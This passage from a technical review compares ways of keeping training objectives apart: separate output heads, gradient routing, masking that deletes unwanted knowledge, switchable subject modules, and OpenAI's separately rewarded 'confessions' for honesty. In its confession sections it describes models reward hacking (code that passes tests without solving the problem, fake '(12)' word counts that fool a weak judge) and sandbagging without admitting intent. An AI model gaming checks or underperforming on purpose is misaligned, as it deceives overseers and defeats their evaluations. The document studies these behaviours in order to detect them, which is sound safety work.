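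The mathematics results are more favourable to separate heads. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give solutions that were both correct and engaging. Separate heads raised the engagement score from 0.716 under single-head DPO to 0.873, with almost the same accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to have come through the shared trunk, because the accuracy head alone scored 0.867 for engagement. In a tutoring task, averaging the heads raised engagement only from 0.446 to 0.451 and lowered accuracy from 0.704 to 0.689.

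Two heads used about 1 GB more memory than one, or roughly half a billion parameters at two bytes each, and replies took 13 per cent longer. Averaging the heads beforehand would remove the extra memory use and delay at deployment, though not during training. A stronger test would give the single-head model the same number of trainable parameters, for example through two output matrices that always receive the same preference pairs, and then reduce it to one ordinary head in the same way. If that model performed worse than the one with a head for each objective, extra capacity during training couldn't explain the difference.

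## Limiting which parameters or outputs an objective can train

Shen and colleagues gave each objective its own output head, but every objective could still change the shared trunk. PRISM used a stop-gradient to prevent one of its policies from changing the trunk. A developer can go further by choosing which parameters each training example can change, or which part of the output each reward can train.

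No single penalty coefficient has the same effect, just as none could match the module-by-module gradient surgery of Cai and colleagues. If g_j and h_j are the gradients of the helpfulness and harm losses for parameter j, a mask m_j changes the penalty's step to

−(g_j + c·m_j·h_j)

If m_j is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary penalty, which changes every parameter that affects harm. If m_j is 1 in a small block of the network and 0 elsewhere, the harm loss changes only that block.

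### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) applies such masks according to the training data. The whole network still makes each prediction, but the mask determines which parts learn from the error. A penalty discourages a network from doing something, whereas routing lets the network learn to do it in a known set of parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards.

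Researchers tested this approach on a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, to remove its ability to write about trees and forests. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, made words such as "tree" train mainly the added neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. In the layers' original neurons, they multiplied the gradient for the most distinctive words by −0.75, which trained the original neurons to predict those words badly. This negative weight is in effect a penalty confined to part of the network, so the experiment combines both approaches.

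When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labelled stories did. When all the forest stories were labelled, the model trained without them was the hardest to retrain on forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

Another experiment shows that routing may need a penalty to work. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and 5–9 to the second half, then trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. If the split had worked, this decoder would fail on 0–4 and succeed on 5–9.

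| Training method | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Only routing and penalties together separated the digits. The main penalty pushes every number in the code towards zero. With routing, encoding digits 0–4 in the second half has no benefit, so nothing opposes the penalty there. In a similar test on colour photographs, routing produced most of the effect but also reduced accuracy.

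### Why related knowledge gathers in one place

If a developer can label unwanted data, the simplest approach is to leave it out of training. Routing becomes useful when the labels are incomplete, because unlabelled examples tend to train the same parameters as the labelled ones. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

Suppose a prediction is the sum of a removable part r and a core part k, and the right answer is 1. Labelled examples have already trained r to 0.9, while k is still 0. When a related example arrives without a label, the remaining error is 0.1. If both parts learn equally fast, r rises to 0.95 and k to 0.05. Deleting r then leaves 0.05 of the ability. If the developer had discarded the labelled examples, k would have had to learn the whole answer from the unlabelled ones and could have reached 1.

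Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled data. DEMix, an older design, uses a separate expert for each kind of data and switches the others off. In the forest experiment, deleting DEMix's forest expert removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

Cloud and colleagues also found absorption across related words. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed the word "California" to one of the numbers passed between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

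Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unwanted knowledge escapes. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and attention heads (components that combine information from different words) for that knowledge. It treats three kinds of data differently:

- Data labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved parameters.
- Data known to be acceptable trains the network with the reserved parameters set to zero.
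- Unlabelled data trains the whole network normally.

They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the parameters reserved for Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English data and 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Filtering always has a leakage of 1 by this measure. However, English and Spanish are easier to separate than most subjects, and all these models were tiny.

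### The cost in general performance

Shilov and colleagues then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. A negative figure means it would need more.

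| Subject | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Related sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Elsewhere, *Beyond Data Filtering* gives the loss in general knowledge as 6 per cent. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same computing budget. The 38 per cent loss in related sciences is more serious, since a developer removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens would usually want to keep medical knowledge.

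Strict masking also limited what the network learned. Before deletion, its knowledge of biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computation. Letting biology data change more of the network reduced this gap to 30 per cent, but deletion then removed slightly less biology knowledge than filtering did.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found the same difficulty in *Memorization Sinks* when they tried to isolate memorised stories. They trained one group of neurons only on repeated stories and the rest only on the other stories. Even with all its neurons in place, the network learned new stories more slowly than an ordinary one. Deleting the memorisation neurons made the network worse, and the damage grew as training went on, because the other neurons had learned to work with them.

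This could explain a result from Cloud and colleagues' largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After brief further training on general text and retraining on two virology examples, the increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on virology text. Setting the reserved parameters to zero during some of the training, as Shilov and colleagues do, should make the rest of the model less dependent on them.

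Ghosal and colleagues' own solution gives each repeated story some extra neurons that are active only for that story. Gradients still reach the shared neurons, which learn patterns common to many stories, while other training tends to overwrite the details of any single one. Those details build up in the story's own neurons, where nothing overwrites them. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the extra neurons removed over half of the advantage on memorised stories, and performance on new stories matched that of ordinarily trained models.

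*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies this design to sources such as individual Wikipedia articles. Each source activates its own pseudo-random set of neurons, and leaving that set inactive removes what is specific to the source. Stricter separation may work better for a broad subject. Shilov and colleagues tried a design close to the one in *Memorization Sinks* on biology, and it preserved more general knowledge than strict masking but gave a worse overall trade-off.

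### Modules that a developer can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that partly separates the parameters trained on different subjects. GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, but changes the rest of the network only some of the time. General text sometimes passes through a randomly chosen module, so the network learns to work with or without it. A developer could then leave the virology modules on for a vetted laboratory and switch them off for everyone else.

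They first tested GRAM on children's stories, treating four of 48 topics as restricted. One of the methods they compared it with, MaxEnt, is a penalty method that trains a finished model on a weighted sum of two losses. One loss preserves performance on the wanted topics, and the other makes the model's predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible. The scores below are the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. "After retraining" means after a short period of training on the removed topics.

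| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched the filtered models, while retraining almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt. Similarly, in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, a model that had unlearned biology through fine-tuning relearned it after 13 million tokens of biology text, whereas the model with deleted parameters needed 92 million. These results are good reasons to prefer separation when someone may retrain the model. But the fine-tuning methods started after the model had learned the subject, while the routing methods worked throughout training. A fairer test would also apply the penalty from the start.

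Roland and colleagues restricted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in 800-million-parameter models. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, with one training run instead of five. So did LoRA, a simpler method that freezes a general model and trains a small set of added parameters for each subject. But when half of the training data had no label, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, as expected from absorption.

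GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each size from 2 billion up. The gap between an ordinary model and one with a subject removed widened with size, but they caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They don't yet know how later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

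### Routing behaviour instead of knowledge

Cloud and colleagues also compared routing with a penalty on behaviour. They wanted an agent moving around a 5 × 5 grid to reach a diamond and not a ghost. The training signal distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares had labels.

The penalty-trained agent received −1 for reaching a labelled ghost and +1 for reaching any diamond or an unlabelled ghost. It learned to avoid labelled ghosts but went to unlabelled ones if they were nearby. A larger penalty would not have helped, because it would have applied only to labelled ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.97, an unlabelled ghost two steps away would still be worth 0.94, more than the 0.86 for a diamond five steps away.

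The routed agent had two expert modules and a gate that mixed their outputs. In labelled episodes, only the expert for the object the agent reached could learn, and the gate learned to favour that expert. In unlabelled episodes, the whole network trained normally. After training, the experimenters used only the diamond expert. With 5 per cent of squares labelled, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

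Here separation achieved something no coefficient on the same penalty could, because the labels determined where learning happened instead of being added to the reward. But this result depends on the remaining expert behaving sensibly by itself. Cloud and colleagues don't expect that to hold in general, since refusing a dangerous request and answering a harmless one may need much of the same computation.

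### A reward for honesty alone

A developer can also separate objectives by output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

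Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 by cheating on a programming task, writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the developer deducted 0.5 for admitting this, the model would earn 0.5 by admitting it and 1 by hiding it, so training would favour hiding it. With separate rewards, the code earns 1 whether or not the model admits cheating. An honest confession earns more than a dishonest one as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true account than a false one.

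Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this condition is easier to meet than it looks, even when the judge makes mistakes. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge, it gets more reward on average by cheating. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a true one should convince the judge more often because it can point to the exact line of code where the model cheated, which is easy to check.

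Simply adding an honesty reward to the answer's reward would not give the same training signal. Let x be the request, y₁ the answer and y₂ the confession, with advantages A₁ and A₂. Keeping the rewards apart gives the policy update

A₁∇log π(y₁|x) + A₂∇log π(y₂|x, y₁)

where π is the policy's probability for each output. Using the total reward for both outputs adds two terms:

A₂∇log π(y₁|x) + A₁∇log π(y₂|x, y₁)

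The term with A₁ averages to zero if the answer's reward doesn't depend on the confession. The term with A₂ trains the model to write answers that lead to high-scoring confessions, which could strengthen the incentive to cheat. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.1 for the answer and only 0.7 for the confession because the model can't tell whether its code works. Cheating earns 0.5 for the answer and 0.9 for the confession because the fault is obvious to the model. Adding the rewards would increase the gap in favor of cheating from 0.4 to 0.6.

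### How honest the confessions were

OpenAI tested the model on several datasets designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average probability that it broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, so if the model broke its instructions in half of them, it failed to confess in 8.8 per cent of those cases.

OpenAI also trained both outputs against a weak judge. The model had to write a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted them. Under the same judge, the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. This supports the argument about incentives, but a wrong word count is unusually easy to demonstrate, so a misleading summary of a long document would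 be a harder test.

Most missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't recognise its mistake. Honesty training can't make a model report a fault it hasn't detected, and a confession may leave out problems that its format doesn't cover. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions don't prevent bad answers.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Confessions were mostly correct even before training when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so on purpose. An informal reproduction outside OpenAI, using a model of about 8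 billion parameters, also found that confessions became more honest with training, but the improvement depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work.

### What can leak between the two outputs

Separate rewards don't give the outputs separate parameters. The same weights write the answer and the confession, so training one can change the other, just as two heads can interfere through a shared trunk. For a small step of size α, training on the confession changes the log-probability of an answer by about

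α·A₂·[∇log π(y₂|x, y₁)·∇log π(y₁|x)]

This effect is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular or the confession has no advantage. It could be helpful if practice in admitting faults made the answers more honest, or harmful if rewarding a model for cheating in its answers also made its confessions less honest.

The weak-judge experiment gives indirect evidence that neither effect was overwhelming. Cheating in the answers increased while the confessions became more honest, so training could make one output worse and the other better even though the same weights produce both. The experiment doesn't show how much the answers would have changed without confession training. Measuring that requires a control model trained without confessions. OpenAI trained one, but neither of its two posts reports how much the answers differed. The leakage that Shilov and colleagues measured can't be used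 to estimate this difference, because it concerns knowledge that remained after they deleted parameters.

Shared weights may also be useful because, while writing a confession, the model has access to the internal activations that produced its answer, including information that never appeared in the text. Barak and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing confessions about the model's own answers with confessions about another model's answers.

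To ensure that the confession reward doesn't change the model's answers, a developer could freeze the main model and use that reward to train only a small set of added parameters, which are switched off while the model writes its answer. Comparing this version with one that shares all its weights would show whether separating the rewards is enough to prevent such changes, or whether the parameters need to be separate too.
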